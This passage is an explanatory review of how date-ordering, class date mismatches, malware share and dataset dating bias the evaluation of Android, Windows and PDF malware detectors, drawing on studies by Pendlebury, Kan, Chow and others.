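MaMaDroid gained 21 points without training on any newer apps. Its average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.60, while its average precision fell from 0.77 to 0.50. Its features were therefore still useful in 2015 and 2016, but the original model scored lower because it labelled too many apps benign. The three detectors stayed in the same order, though the gap between MaMaDroid and Drebin shrank from 26 points to 9.

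### Two more years of apps

Kan and colleagues extended the dataset to December 2018, bringing it to 259,230 apps, of which 26,387 were malware. They left out MaMaDroid and tested Drebin and DeepDrebin on all four years after 2014, again without retraining.

| Test | Drebin F1 | DeepDrebin F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Training on later samples | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Date order | 0.47 | 0.36 |

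The two studies report similar results for the years they share, 2015 and 2016. Drebin's AUT was 0.61 in the extended study and 0.58 in the original, and DeepDrebin's was 0.64 in both. The studies only partly confirm each other, because they share several researchers and both draw on AndroZoo. Their counts also imply that each used 57,740 apps from 2014 for training, so many of the apps may be the same.

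Over the longer period, DeepDrebin lost its lead.

| Test year | Drebin AUT | DeepDrebin AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

DeepDrebin was ahead of Drebin only in 2016. Kan and colleagues conclude that DeepDrebin's greater robustness in the earlier study does not hold consistently, and that the two detectors perform about equally over four years. Ending the test after two years instead of one would have changed the better-scoring detector from Drebin to DeepDrebin.

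The decline was also uneven. Drebin's AUT stayed at 0.74 or 0.75 for the first three quarters of 2015 and had fallen to 0.31 by the first quarter of 2017. It recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018, then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. The model was the same throughout, so the recovery must have come from the test apps. For example, malware in some months may have more closely resembled the malware of 2014.

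Drebin wrongly flagged 596 benign apps in the first two years and 2,605 in the next two, and its precision dropped noticeably after the 24th month. A detector can therefore start by missing new malware and only later raise many false alarms.

Raising the share of malware in training helped less over four years than over two. The tuning procedure set the share at 55% for Drebin this time, which raised its AUT from 0.61 to 0.64 over the first two years but only from 0.50 to 0.51 over all four. False alarms over the four years rose from 3,201 to 12,053. For DeepDrebin, the procedure set the share at 20%, and the four-year AUT rose from 0.49 to 0.53.

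Kan and colleagues also tuned Drebin for recall, which led to a training set that was 95% malware. Drebin then missed 5,878 malware samples instead of 13,251, but it raised 48,891 false alarms, about one for every four benign apps.

### A score that doesn't fit

DeepDrebin's F1 of 0.36 in date order is hard to reconcile with the other results in the same study. Its monthly scores average 0.49. A monthly average can differ from a score calculated on all the verdicts pooled together, but the published error counts also suggest a score above 0.36.

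If 10% of the 57,740 training apps were malware, the test data contained about 20,613 malware samples. DeepDrebin missed 13,180 of them and so caught 7,433, and it raised 4,711 false alarms. That gives

F1 = 2 × 7,433 / (2 × 7,433 + 4,711 + 13,180) = 0.45

The same calculation for Drebin gives 0.47, which matches its published score. DeepDrebin's calculated score stays above 0.40 if the assumed share of malware in the 2014 data is changed to 8% or 12%, the limits Kan and colleagues set for each month.

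The 0.36 may come from a different training run, since training the same neural network again can give different results. A fall from 0.84 to between 0.45 and 0.49 seems a better estimate than a fall to 0.36, and it is more consistent with Drebin's result.

### How much of the fall is drift?

The extended study makes it possible to roughly separate drift from the inflation caused by the random split. In the first three months after training, before the models had much time to age, Drebin's AUT was 0.75 and DeepDrebin's was 0.72.

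| | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation F1 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AUT, first three months | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| AUT, all four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Drebin scored about 10 points below its cross-validation score almost immediately, and lost another 25 as it aged. The 10 points are the nearest available estimate of how much the random split inflates a fresh detector's score. The other 25 depend on how long the owner leaves the detector unchanged, so someone who retrains it will lose less. The inflation therefore has no single figure. The cross-validation score of 0.85 overstates Drebin's performance by about 10 points for someone who plans to use the model for three months, and by about 35 for someone who plans to use it for four years.

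The 10 points could be too high or too low.

These figures could be too high because the models had different amounts of training data. Each cross-validation model trained on about 233,000 apps from five years, while the date-order model trained on 57,740 apps from one year. More training data usually helps, whatever its dates. Cross-validation within 2014 alone would have kept the amounts much closer.

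The cross-validation scores could be too low because Kan and colleagues chose their 10,000 features using only the 2014 apps. The cross-validation models therefore couldn't use a network address or system function that first appeared in 2017. An ordinary cross-validation could have used such features and might have scored higher than 0.85. Adding them wouldn't change Drebin's date-order score much, since Drebin ignores features that its training apps lack.

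### Leaving uncertain apps undecided

Withholding the detector's least certain verdicts and having a person check those apps instead can avoid some of the loss from drift without new training data. Both studies tried this.

| Study | Detector | Apps left undecided | AUT without this option | AUT with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two years | Drebin | 10,283 (14%) | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Original, two years | MaMaDroid | 3,595 (5%) | 0.32 | 0.28 |
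| Extended, four years | Drebin | 29,391 (15%) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Extended, four years | DeepDrebin | 35,127 (17%) | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The scores in the last column aren't directly comparable with those of a detector that has to classify every app. Checking 35,127 apps over four years is about 24 a day, and many of them would be harmless. MaMaDroid's score even fell, so its uncertain classifications weren't reliably the wrong ones.

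### Two opposite results for mismatched dates

Both studies also tested the effect of taking malware and benign apps from different periods, and they got opposite results for Drebin. Its F1 was higher with mismatched dates than in proper date order in the original study (0.77 versus 0.58), but lower in the extended study (0.30 versus 0.47).

The first result is in the expected direction. These are the periods that Pendlebury and colleagues used:

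| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from | 2014 | 2015 |
| Benign apps from | January–June 2016 | July–December 2016 |

The malware is older than the benign apps in both the training and test data, so signs of age help a detector. MaMaDroid's F1 also rose, from 0.32 to 0.65.

The two tests also cover different years of malware. The mismatched test uses only malware from 2015, the year right after the training malware, whereas the date-order test also includes malware from 2016. Drebin does much better in the first year after training, whatever the dates of the benign apps. In the extended study, with matching dates, its AUT was 0.72 for 2015 alone. Compared with that figure, the mismatch may have added only about 5 points to Drebin's score, not 19. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different sets of features and an AUT isn't quite the same as a pooled F1.

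In the mismatched test, the detector also trains on benign apps that are newer than the test malware. The test therefore has both flaws, even though its malware samples are in date order.

In the extended study, only one of the four comparisons at 10% test malware shows a clear drop.

| Detector | Malware in training | F1, mismatched dates | F1, date order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
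| DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The two results with 90% training malware are slightly higher when the dates are mismatched. The DeepDrebin comparison with 10% training malware is hard to interpret because of the doubts about the 0.36. So the studies conflict mainly on one result for Drebin.

### Did the mismatch change direction?

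That result could have come from a reversed mismatch, in which the malware is older than the benign apps in the training set and newer in the test set, or the other way round. Liu and colleagues found that this reversal makes a detector fail almost completely. Kan and colleagues write that the test malware came after the training malware and that the periods of malware and benign apps didn't overlap. Their description fits a reversal, but also a mismatch in the same direction in both sets.

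The published scores offer a way to check. Kan and colleagues report each F1 twice, once with 10% malware in the test and once with 90%. At 90% there are so few benign apps that precision is close to 1, so F1 is approximately 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. Rearranging gives

R ≈ F1 / (2 − F1)

Drebin's F1 in the mismatched test with 90% malware was 0.31, so its recall was about 0.18. With that recall, its F1 of 0.30 with 10% malware implies a precision of about 0.83. The same calculation works for the other tests.

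| Study and test | F1, 10% malware | F1, 90% malware | Estimated recall | Estimated precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mismatched dates | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Original, date order | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Extended, mismatched dates | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Extended, date order | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The method seems to work reasonably well. It gives a recall of 0.36 for the extended date-order test, which matches the figure implied by the published error counts. The precision estimates are less exact because they are sensitive to rounding in the F1 scores.

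In the extended mismatched test, Drebin missed about four fifths of the malware but flagged fewer than 1% of the benign apps. A full reversal is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have produced many false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' reversal tests, Drebin flagged 77% and 84% of the benign apps. The extended study had shorter gaps and less malware in the training data, both of which would reduce false alarms, but probably not to under 1%.

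A more likely explanation is that the test malware was too new. Suppose a detector trains on malware from 2014 and benign apps from 2016, and is then tested on malware from 2017 and benign apps from 2018. The malware is older than the benign apps in both sets, but the 2017 malware will use many functions that were common in 2016 and rare in 2014, which the detector has learned to treat as signs of a benign app. It will miss much of that malware and raise few false alarms, as Drebin did. This couldn't happen to the same extent in the original study, because the test malware was older than the benign training apps.

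If this is right, the score depends both on which class is older and on whether the test malware is closer in age to the training malware or to the benign training apps.

The 2014 feature list may also have affected the score. It excluded every feature that first appeared after that year, including many that would most clearly identify a newer benign app, so the detector could benefit less from a date mismatch. That could explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell below 0.47.

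Neither study was designed to isolate the effect of mismatched dates, since each also changed the test period of the malware. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about that effect.

### Windows programs

Kan and colleagues expected detectors for Windows programs and PDF files to lose accuracy more slowly than those for Android apps. Android changes quickly and its apps come from many markets, while Windows has a longer development cycle and the PDF format is stable. They tested one published collection of each kind.

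The Windows test used EMBER, a collection of features extracted from program files, such as header fields and counts of web addresses. The combined data for 2017 and 2018 covered 255,499 benign and 148,231 malicious programs. A model made of many small decision trees trained on the first three months of 2017 and classified programs from the following 21 months. The model's AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months.

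The Windows detector must have caught a much larger fraction of the malware than Drebin did, because the proportion of malware in the tests can't account for this difference. About 37% of the EMBER programs were malware, which raises precision compared with a test with 10% malware. But Drebin's average recall over its first two years was 0.49, so even with perfect precision its F1 would have been only about 0.66.

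The labels are a more serious problem for the comparison, because EMBER counted a program as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, whereas the Android studies required four. Malware that 40 engines agree on is probably easier to recognise, for new and old models alike. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that Windows malware changes more slowly than Android malware.

Drift may not explain the whole decline. The detector's recall dropped sharply at the start of 2018, and its F1 then settled at a lower level. EMBER's creators had deliberately included more elusive malware in the 2018 collection. That choice would cause a sudden drop where the 2018 collection begins, even if Windows malware in general had hardly changed.

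Kan and colleagues again tried a higher share of malware in the training data. Raising it from 25% to 50% increased the AUT from 0.80 to 0.83 and kept F1 fairly stable through 2018, mainly because recall rose, though precision fell.

### PDF files

The PDF collection comes from Hidost, a tool that describes a file by the paths in its internal structure. The collection contains 1,465,737 benign and 102,234 malicious files from 14 weeks between July and October 2012. At least five antivirus engines had flagged each malicious file. A random forest trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks, with small dips in the third and fifth. Raising the share of malware in the training data from 4% to 10% removed the second dip and brought the AUT to 0.98.

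Kan and colleagues give two possible reasons for the stable result. Many malicious PDFs carry out their attack through embedded JavaScript, which may make them easier to identify from their structure. Ten weeks may also be too short for much drift to appear.

The Android results support the second reason. Drebin's AUT barely changed in the first nine months of its test, then fell by about half over the next year and a half. If Kan and colleagues had stopped after ten weeks, Android malware would have looked stable too. The PDF test is good evidence that a detector can score very well on files from the next two months, but little evidence of how the detector would score a year later.

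## Which rules keep dates from biasing a test?

Pendlebury and colleagues set the usual rules, three conditions called C1, C2 and C3 for dividing a dataset into training and test samples. Allix and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already called for C1, while C2 and C3 were new. All three are still in use. *DRMD* (2025), which introduces a detector trained by reinforcement learning, restates them as the requirements for a valid test.

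Below, Tr is the training set, Ts is the test set, and time(s) is the date of sample s. The researcher divides the test period into slots of equal length Δ, usually one month, and scores the detector separately in each slot.

### C1: training samples come before test samples

time(s_i) < time(s_j), for all s_i in Tr and all s_j in Ts

Every training sample must be older than every test sample, so that a detector can't train on malware families that didn't yet exist when the test samples appeared. This rule covers only the dates of the samples, so a researcher who follows it can still let in later information through the labels or the choice of features and settings.

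C1 also allows malware and benign apps to come from different periods. MaMaDroid's original dataset had 35,493 malware samples from October 2010 to May 2016, but its 8,447 benign apps came from only two periods, April to November 2013 and March 2016. Sorting these samples by date would leave the 5,314 malware samples from 2015 without any benign apps from that year.

### C2: both classes come from the same window

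t_min ≤ time(s_k) ≤ t_max, for all s_k in the slot [t, t + Δ)

Rule C2 requires the malware and benign samples in each test slot to come from the same period, so that a detector can't score well by recognising their age. The formula Pendlebury and colleagues give for C2 doesn't enforce this. It requires every sample's date to lie between t_min and t_max, but they define these as the earliest and latest dates in the slot, so any set of samples satisfies it. A researcher checking C2 should therefore compare the dates of the two classes directly.

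C2 works best with short slots. In a one-year slot, all the malware could be from January and all the benign apps from December. With monthly slots, the gap between them can't exceed a few weeks.

C2 also works only if dates mean the same thing for both classes. If a researcher dates malware by its first arrival at VirusTotal and benign apps by their release in a store, both sets can be dated March 2024 even though some of the malware is years older. C2 also doesn't prevent the two classes from coming from different markets.

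Pendlebury and colleagues say that the training data should follow C2 as well. They say a mismatch confined to the training data can make the detector sensitive to irrelevant features but doesn't bias the evaluation.

This is correct for a finished detector. The detector that learned the menu-function rule from old malware and new benign apps scores 50% when both test classes are new, and its user would get the same accuracy. The mismatched training dates made the detector worse, and the test correctly measures the result.

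Mismatched dates in the training data can make comparisons between methods misleading. A method might score badly only because its training data had mismatched dates, and the best-scoring method might simply be the one that relies least on date-specific features. If the data used to choose a detector's settings have the same mismatch, the researcher will pick settings that help the detector recognise the age of samples.

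### C3: the test has a realistic share of malware

δ ≈ σ̂

Here δ is the average share of malware in the test and σ̂ is the estimated share among real programs. C3 prevents an unrealistically high share of malware from raising precision and F1. It applies only to the test data, so researchers may train on whatever share of malware works best.

The proportion of malware in a dataset can have a large effect on a detector's score. Chow and colleagues sampled 19,645 malware apps from Google Play for 2021 to 2023 and combined them with two different numbers of benign apps. The Drebin detector's AUT, averaged over several splits, was 0.59 with 42% malware and 0.43 with 10%.

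Because δ is the average share of malware, a test could satisfy C3 with 20% malware in its first year and none in its second. Pendlebury and colleagues avoided this by keeping the share close to 10% every month. That also helps with C2, since two classes in a nearly constant ratio are spread over time in nearly the same way.

Nobody knows the true share of malware, so applying C3 requires an estimate. Researchers can make their results less dependent on that estimate by publishing recall and the false-positive rate, from which readers can calculate F1 for any share.

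### Why cross-validation needs C2 and C3 too

Cross-validation violates C1 by design, but it can still estimate how well the detector would work if programs didn't change. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that even this estimate requires C2 and C3. Shuffling removes most of the effect of drift, but it doesn't remove a date mismatch or an excess of malware.

MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 was therefore not a valid estimate even for a world without drift.

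Cross-validation over five years trains a detector on samples from the whole period it is tested on, but a new detector has no samples from the period ahead. Cross-validation within the most recent training year probably better estimates how a new detector would do on programs like those in its latest training data.

### One number for a whole test period

A test in monthly slots produces many scores, which makes detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise them with AUT, the area under the curve of a score over time:

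AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_(k+1))] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

N is the number of slots and f(x_k) is the score in slot k. The score can be F1, precision, recall or another measure that runs from 0 to 1. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For a detector with monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5,

AUT = (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73

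The ordinary mean is 0.725. The two differ slightly because the first and last months count half as much as the others in AUT.

Each monthly score should use only that month's verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues also describe cumulative scores, which pool all verdicts up to a given month. These give a smoother curve, but good early months can hide a recent decline, so an AUT computed from them needs a separate label.

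AUT does not show whether a detector is getting better or worse. The same four scores in reverse order, from an improving detector, also give an AUT of 0.73, as does a score of 0.73 every month. Computing AUT over shorter observation windows recovers some of this information. In the example, AUT is 0.85 for the first two months and 0.60 for the last two.

On real data, shorter windows can change which detector looks better. Drebin and DeepDrebin nearly tied over the four years that Kan and colleagues tested. In three-month windows, DeepDrebin was nine points ahead at the start of 2016 (0.59 to 0.50) and eight points behind a year later (0.23 to 0.31). Someone who plans to replace the detector after three months needs the short windows, while someone who can't retrain it needs the full four years. It is best to choose the window before seeing the results, because almost any detector will score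 higher than its rival in a few of the 16 three-month windows.

The slope of the monthly scores is also useful. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between all pairs of months. In the four-month example, it is about −0.12, a loss of about 12 F1 points a month. Reversing the order of the scores would make it about +0.12.

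Herzog and colleagues tested ten Android detectors on 30 months of apps ending in December 2024. They updated each detector every month with 50 to 400 new labels, but performance still trended downward for every detector at every label count. The decline was mild or absent on three older datasets, so its size depends heavily on the data.

### A complete design for five years of apps

Suppose a researcher has 500 malware samples and 4,500 benign apps from Google Play for each month from January 2021 to December 2025. The set contains 300,000 apps, 10% of them malware. The researcher dates every app by when Google Play published it.

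Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 apps per slot as a rule of thumb, but 5,000 gives steadier scores. If the detector catches half of the malware, the margin of error on a month's recall is about 4 points with 500 malware samples and about 10 points with 100. Very small slots can distort the whole result. Chow and colleagues found only 75 samples for December 2016 in the Transcendent dataset, and leaving that month out raised one detector's average yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

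**Splitting.** The researcher divides the apps by date before doing anything else.

| Apps from | Number of apps | Use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 – August 2022 | 100,000 | choosing features and training trial models |
| September – December 2022 | 20,000 | validation: choosing settings |
| January 2023 – December 2025 | 180,000 | 36 monthly tests |

Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend separating the test data early and storing them apart until the final evaluation. The test period here is longer than the training period, as Pendlebury and colleagues prefer, so that a long decline in the detector's performance has time to appear.

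To choose features, the researcher extracts them from the first 20 months of apps and keeps, for example, the 10,000 with the largest weights. Any quantity calculated across many apps, such as how rare a feature is, must also come from these months alone. Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that researchers often calculate such quantities over the entire dataset by mistake.

**Choosing settings.** The four validation months stand in for the future. The researcher can use them to set the detector's threshold and the share of malware in the training data. For the latter, Kan and colleagues provide a search procedure:

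1. Remove benign apps from the training data until malware makes up a given share, keeping the benign apps the model is least sure about.
2. Train a model and calculate its AUT over the validation months, where the share of malware stays realistic.
3. Repeat for other shares, in steps of five percentage points, for example.
4. Keep the share with the highest AUT, provided the error rate is below a chosen limit.

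A limit on false alarms set during validation may not hold for long. When Kan and colleagues tuned Drebin for recall, they allowed false alarms on at most 5% of the benign validation apps, but the rate was later about one in four. Validating on apps from right after the training period is a fair way to choose between settings, though it can't guarantee an error rate years later.

Once the settings are fixed, the researcher trains a final model on all 24 months, ideally with the labels available at the end of 2022, and runs it on each month from January 2023. But the test labels should be recent. If the detector is updated monthly during the test, each update may use only apps and labels from earlier months.

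Leaving out apps with one to three VirusTotal detections also biases the test. According to Chow and colleagues, a threshold of four detections excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that have any. One solution would be to run the detector on these excluded apps too and report separately how many it flags.

Test results should include precision, recall and F1 for each month, along with the number of malware and benign samples. The summary could give AUT for all 36 months and for each year, the slope, and a cross-validation score from within 2022 as an estimate of performance without drift. Another split of the same five years might give a different AUT, so a comparison of detectors should average over several splits.

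Pendlebury and colleagues released a Python library, also called TESSERACT, that splits a dataset by date, checks the share of malware and calculates AUT.

### Two checks for an existing dataset

The quickest way to look for a date mismatch is to count the malware and benign samples for each month. But some datasets lack dates, and the counts don't measure how much a mismatch affects a particular detector. Two further checks can help.

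A researcher can test a detector on samples with the dates reversed. If the training set pairs malware from 2012 with benign apps from 2019, the test set should pair malware from 2019 with benign apps from 2012. This takes few new samples, because 500 of each class are enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. The new apps should come from the same markets as the old ones and be labelled by the same rule.

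As in the reversal test by Liu and colleagues, accuracy far below 50% would show that the detector recognises the apps' age, while accuracy near 50% could be due to drift alone. High accuracy would suggest that the detector hardly relies on dates. The researcher should also test the new malware alongside benign apps from 2019 that the detector hasn't seen, because the resulting score is closer to the accuracy a user would get.

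Liu and colleagues reversed the dates as an experiment and don't propose doing so as a routine test. Using the reversal to check a dataset is an inference from their results.

To check for date bias, the researcher ranks the detector's features by how much they contribute to the verdicts for each class, then looks up in Google's documentation when Android added or withdrew them. Bias is likely if the recently added features all count towards the class with the newer samples, whether that is malware or benign apps.

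This check has more support in the literature. Liu and colleagues recommend using explanation methods to understand why a detector performs well, and they used date-specific features to judge whether detectors were reliable. Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend these methods for finding features that separate the classes but are unrelated to the security problem. They also advise researchers to define in advance what the detector should learn.

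Neither group gives a cut-off for how many date-specific features are too many. A simple cut-off probably wouldn't work, because withdrawn features can rank highly for malware even when the dates match.

The length of the feature list matters too. When Liu and colleagues used old malware and new benign apps, withdrawn features clearly separated the two classes in the top ten, but much less so in the top twenty, where they appeared for 88% of the malware and 65% of the benign apps. Added features separated the classes more consistently, appearing in the top twenty for only 20% of the malware and 92% of the benign apps.

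A measure from *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) might catch some of the age-revealing features missing from Google's documentation. It marks each feature significantly associated with one class as +1 for malware or −1 for benign, then checks whether the sign stays the same in later data. The measure is meant to track drift, but a researcher could also use it to compare a suspect dataset with a small one that has matching dates. Features whose sign differs between the two would be worth inspecting more closely.

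## Can a test in date order still mislead?

Two datasets that follow the same rules can still produce very different scores. APIGraph (2020) and Transcendent (2022) both contain Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and follow C1, C2 and C3. For each dataset, Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, repeating this for every pair of consecutive years. The table shows the average AUT over the four test years.

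| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

MalScan analyses how an app's functions call one another. RAMDA is a neural network that uses permissions, system messages and sensitive system calls, and HCC is Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector. The five detectors use very different methods, but all scored 16 to 20 points higher on APIGraph.

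The two datasets are similar in size but differ in several other ways.

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Date used | first submission to VirusTotal | build date in the file |
| Detections required for malware | 15 | 4 |
| Benign apps found on Google Play | 99.99% | 95% |
| Malware found on Google Play | 10% | 49% |
| Apps from 2014–2018 | 241,611 | 259,230 |

The malware in the two datasets also differs. Chow and colleagues measured family overlap, the share of test malware whose family already appears in the training data. With 2014 as the training year, new families steadily replaced old ones in Transcendent, while APIGraph showed no clear trend.

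### Four dates for one app

An Android app can have at least four dates, and each records a different event.

| Date | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build date | the last change to the file of compiled code | easy to alter and often missing |
| Upload date | when Google Play published the app | exists only for apps on Google Play |
| Collection date | when AndroZoo downloaded the app | depends on when the archive visited the market |
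| First submission | when VirusTotal first received the file | can be long after release |

Android's development tools have left out the build date by default since 2016. Recent apps often list it as 1980 (Fu, Pei and Tanha, 2026, *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset*).

Other dates inside the app can be just as unreliable. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) orders samples from five malware families by the latest modification date of any file in the app. It discards dates outside 2000–2025, but the earliest sample in four of the families is still dated 28 or 29 February 2008, and the earliest in the fifth is dated 1 January 2005. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, so these dates are probably default or false values.

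Some researchers prefer VirusTotal dates for this reason. *ActDroid* (2024) uses them because they are more reliable than dates inside the file. A malware author can't easily backdate a submission, but VirusTotal may receive a file late. *Fast & Furious* reports that VirusTotal first analysed 37 samples from the Drebin collection in 2013 and 2014, although the collection ended in October 2012.

These two errors affect a test differently. Suppose a researcher trains on apps dated before 2020 and tests on later ones. If a malware author gives a 2021 sample a build date of 2015, it ends up in the training data, so the model trains on malware from the test period. If a 2018 sample doesn't reach VirusTotal until 2021, it ends up in the test data. Part of the test is then older, and probably easier, than the dates suggest, though the model hasn't trained on later samples.

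### How late are the VirusTotal dates?

Chow and colleagues compared dates for about 430,000 apps that Google Play published from 2021 to 2023. For each month, they compared the set of apps published that month (A) with the set that reached VirusTotal or AndroZoo that month (B). Their measure was cosine similarity, which for two sets is

similarity = |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

| Year | VirusTotal, benign | VirusTotal, malware | AndroZoo, benign | AndroZoo, malware |
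|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2023 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.2 means that only one in five apps published in a month reached VirusTotal that month.

A constant delay would also lower the similarity, but it wouldn't change the order of the apps. Chow and colleagues therefore used dynamic time warping, which stretches and shifts one timeline to fit another as closely as possible. They compared the remaining mismatch with the mismatch for random dates chosen after each app's upload. For malware, the mismatch for VirusTotal dates was 85% of that for random dates in 2021, 98% in 2022 and 100% in 2023. It was lower for AndroZoo's collection dates, at 65%, 76% and 90%.

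VirusTotal dates are therefore a poor guide to the month Google Play published a malicious app. They may still be good enough to separate apps published several years apart, but this comparison didn't test that.

Fu and colleagues judged VirusTotal dates more favourably, concluding that they and upload dates are both reliable. They looked up when Android introduced each system function and used the introduction date of an app's newest function as the earliest possible date for that app. In a dataset of 40,000 apps, at most 0.02% contained a function introduced in a later year than the app's recorded date.

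But the check can only find dates that are too early. An app from 2021 that reached VirusTotal in 2024 would pass, because all of its functions existed by 2024. Late submission is the main weakness of VirusTotal dates, so the check is weak evidence that they are reliable.

Testing in date order can leave other problems in place, as the same dataset shows. All 36,000 benign apps have upload dates, but only 788 of the 4,000 malware samples do. Fu and colleagues used VirusTotal to date the rest, so a date often means something different for malware than for benign apps.

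The classes also have different ages in the training data. Two thirds of the training malware is from 2021, compared with 28% of the benign training apps. All 400 malware samples from 2024 went into the test set, so the training data has 5,400 benign apps from 2024 but no malware from that year. If the test malware really is from 2024, this mismatch probably lowered the detector's F1, which was 0.89, because new malware would resemble the newer benign apps. But VirusTotal supplied the dates for 383 of the 400 malware test samples. If many of them are older than their dates, signs of age could have helped the detector identify them as malware.

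### Old malware that reappears

Even an accurate build date may not show when people encounter an app. Chow and colleagues confirmed with industry partners that malware can keep circulating for years. The contents of a dataset selected by build date can therefore depend on when researchers assemble it.

To test this, they repeated Transcendent's malware selection, using build dates and the original number of samples per month. They drew three versions from everything in AndroZoo in May 2025, and three from only the apps AndroZoo had at the time of the original selection.

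In the 2025 versions, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. This family overlap also varied less between the three versions. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference to old malware that reappeared after 2019. A change in AndroZoo's sources could have had a similar effect, for example if the archive later added an old malware collection.

A researcher who builds a dataset soon after the period it covers will miss malware that surfaces late. Higher family overlap would probably make the malware easier to detect, but in this experiment Chow and colleagues compared only the families, not detector scores.

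### Lucky splits

After settling the dates, a researcher still has to choose where to split the data into training and test sets. Chow and colleagues found that this choice can change which detector looks best. The table gives AUT on Transcendent for four detectors, each trained on data from the year before the test year.

| Detector | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
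| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018 data would have ranked MalScan first, but on 2016 data it was 33 points behind Drebin. Both tests follow C1, C2 and C3, and a researcher who ran only one of them could not tell from its result that the other would differ.

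Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. They propose averaging over several splits, a measure they name A-AUT (average area under time). For k successive splits, it consists of a mean and a standard deviation:

μ = (1/k) × Σ AUT_i

σ = √[(1/k) × Σ (AUT_i − μ)²]

The training and test windows move forward together. With one-year windows and data from 2014 to 2019, the first split trains on 2014 and tests on 2015, and the fifth trains on 2018 and tests on 2019. The test window can also be longer, so that a detector trained on 2014 is tested on 2015 and 2016.

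A high σ doesn't necessarily mean a detector is unstable, because some years are harder than others. All four detectors in the table did best in 2018. The differences within each year are more useful for comparing detectors. Drebin beat DeepDrebin by 2, 1 and 8 points in the first three years and lost by 2 points in the last, so its small lead in the mean comes mostly from 2017. When means are close, Chow and colleagues also require the separate AUT figures.

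Some of the variation that looks like luck may come from a change in sampling. Transcendent selected its 2014–2016 apps in mid-2017 and its 2017–2018 apps in early 2019. Only the 2017 test trains on apps from one selection and tests on apps from the other, and three of the four detectors had their lowest score on it. The 2018 test uses only apps from the second selection.

A-AUT with one-year windows also covers less than a long test, because it estimates only how a detector would do if its owner rebuilt it every year. Drebin's AUT for 2018 was 0.80 after training on apps from 2017, but only 0.39 when Kan and colleagues trained it on apps from 2014. The two datasets have the same numbers of malware and benign apps, so the age of the training data probably explains most of the difference.

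### Does the VirusTotal threshold explain the puzzle?

A higher VirusTotal threshold leaves out malware that few engines recognise, which may make the remaining samples easier to detect. APIGraph required 15 detections and Transcendent required four, so the threshold could explain some of the gap between them.

Chow and colleagues replaced the malware in each dataset with new samples chosen at different detection thresholds, then tested HCC. On APIGraph, lowering the threshold from 15 detections to four reduced the AUT only from 0.84 to 0.83, but lowering it to two reduced the AUT to 0.77. The effect was larger in the last 18 months of the test, when the AUT was 0.84 at 15 detections, 0.79 at four and 0.68 at two. On Transcendent, HCC's average yearly AUT was 0.46 at the original threshold of four, 0.45 at two and 0.50 at 15, and neither change was statistically significant.

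In the APIGraph experiment, Chow and colleagues selected the new malware by build date because VirusTotal dates weren't available for every replacement sample. At a threshold of four, the new malware matched Transcendent's malware in both threshold and type of date, yet the score barely changed.

The new samples still came from the same kinds of source as APIGraph's original ones, including VirusShare, while nearly all the benign apps came from Google Play. In the market experiment, pairing malware and benign apps from different sources raised F1 by roughly 10 to 22 points, similar to the gap between the two datasets. The difference in source is therefore the most likely main cause of the gap. This is an inference, because Chow and colleagues don't measure how much each possible cause contributes, and nobody has rebuilt APIGraph with both classes from the same market.

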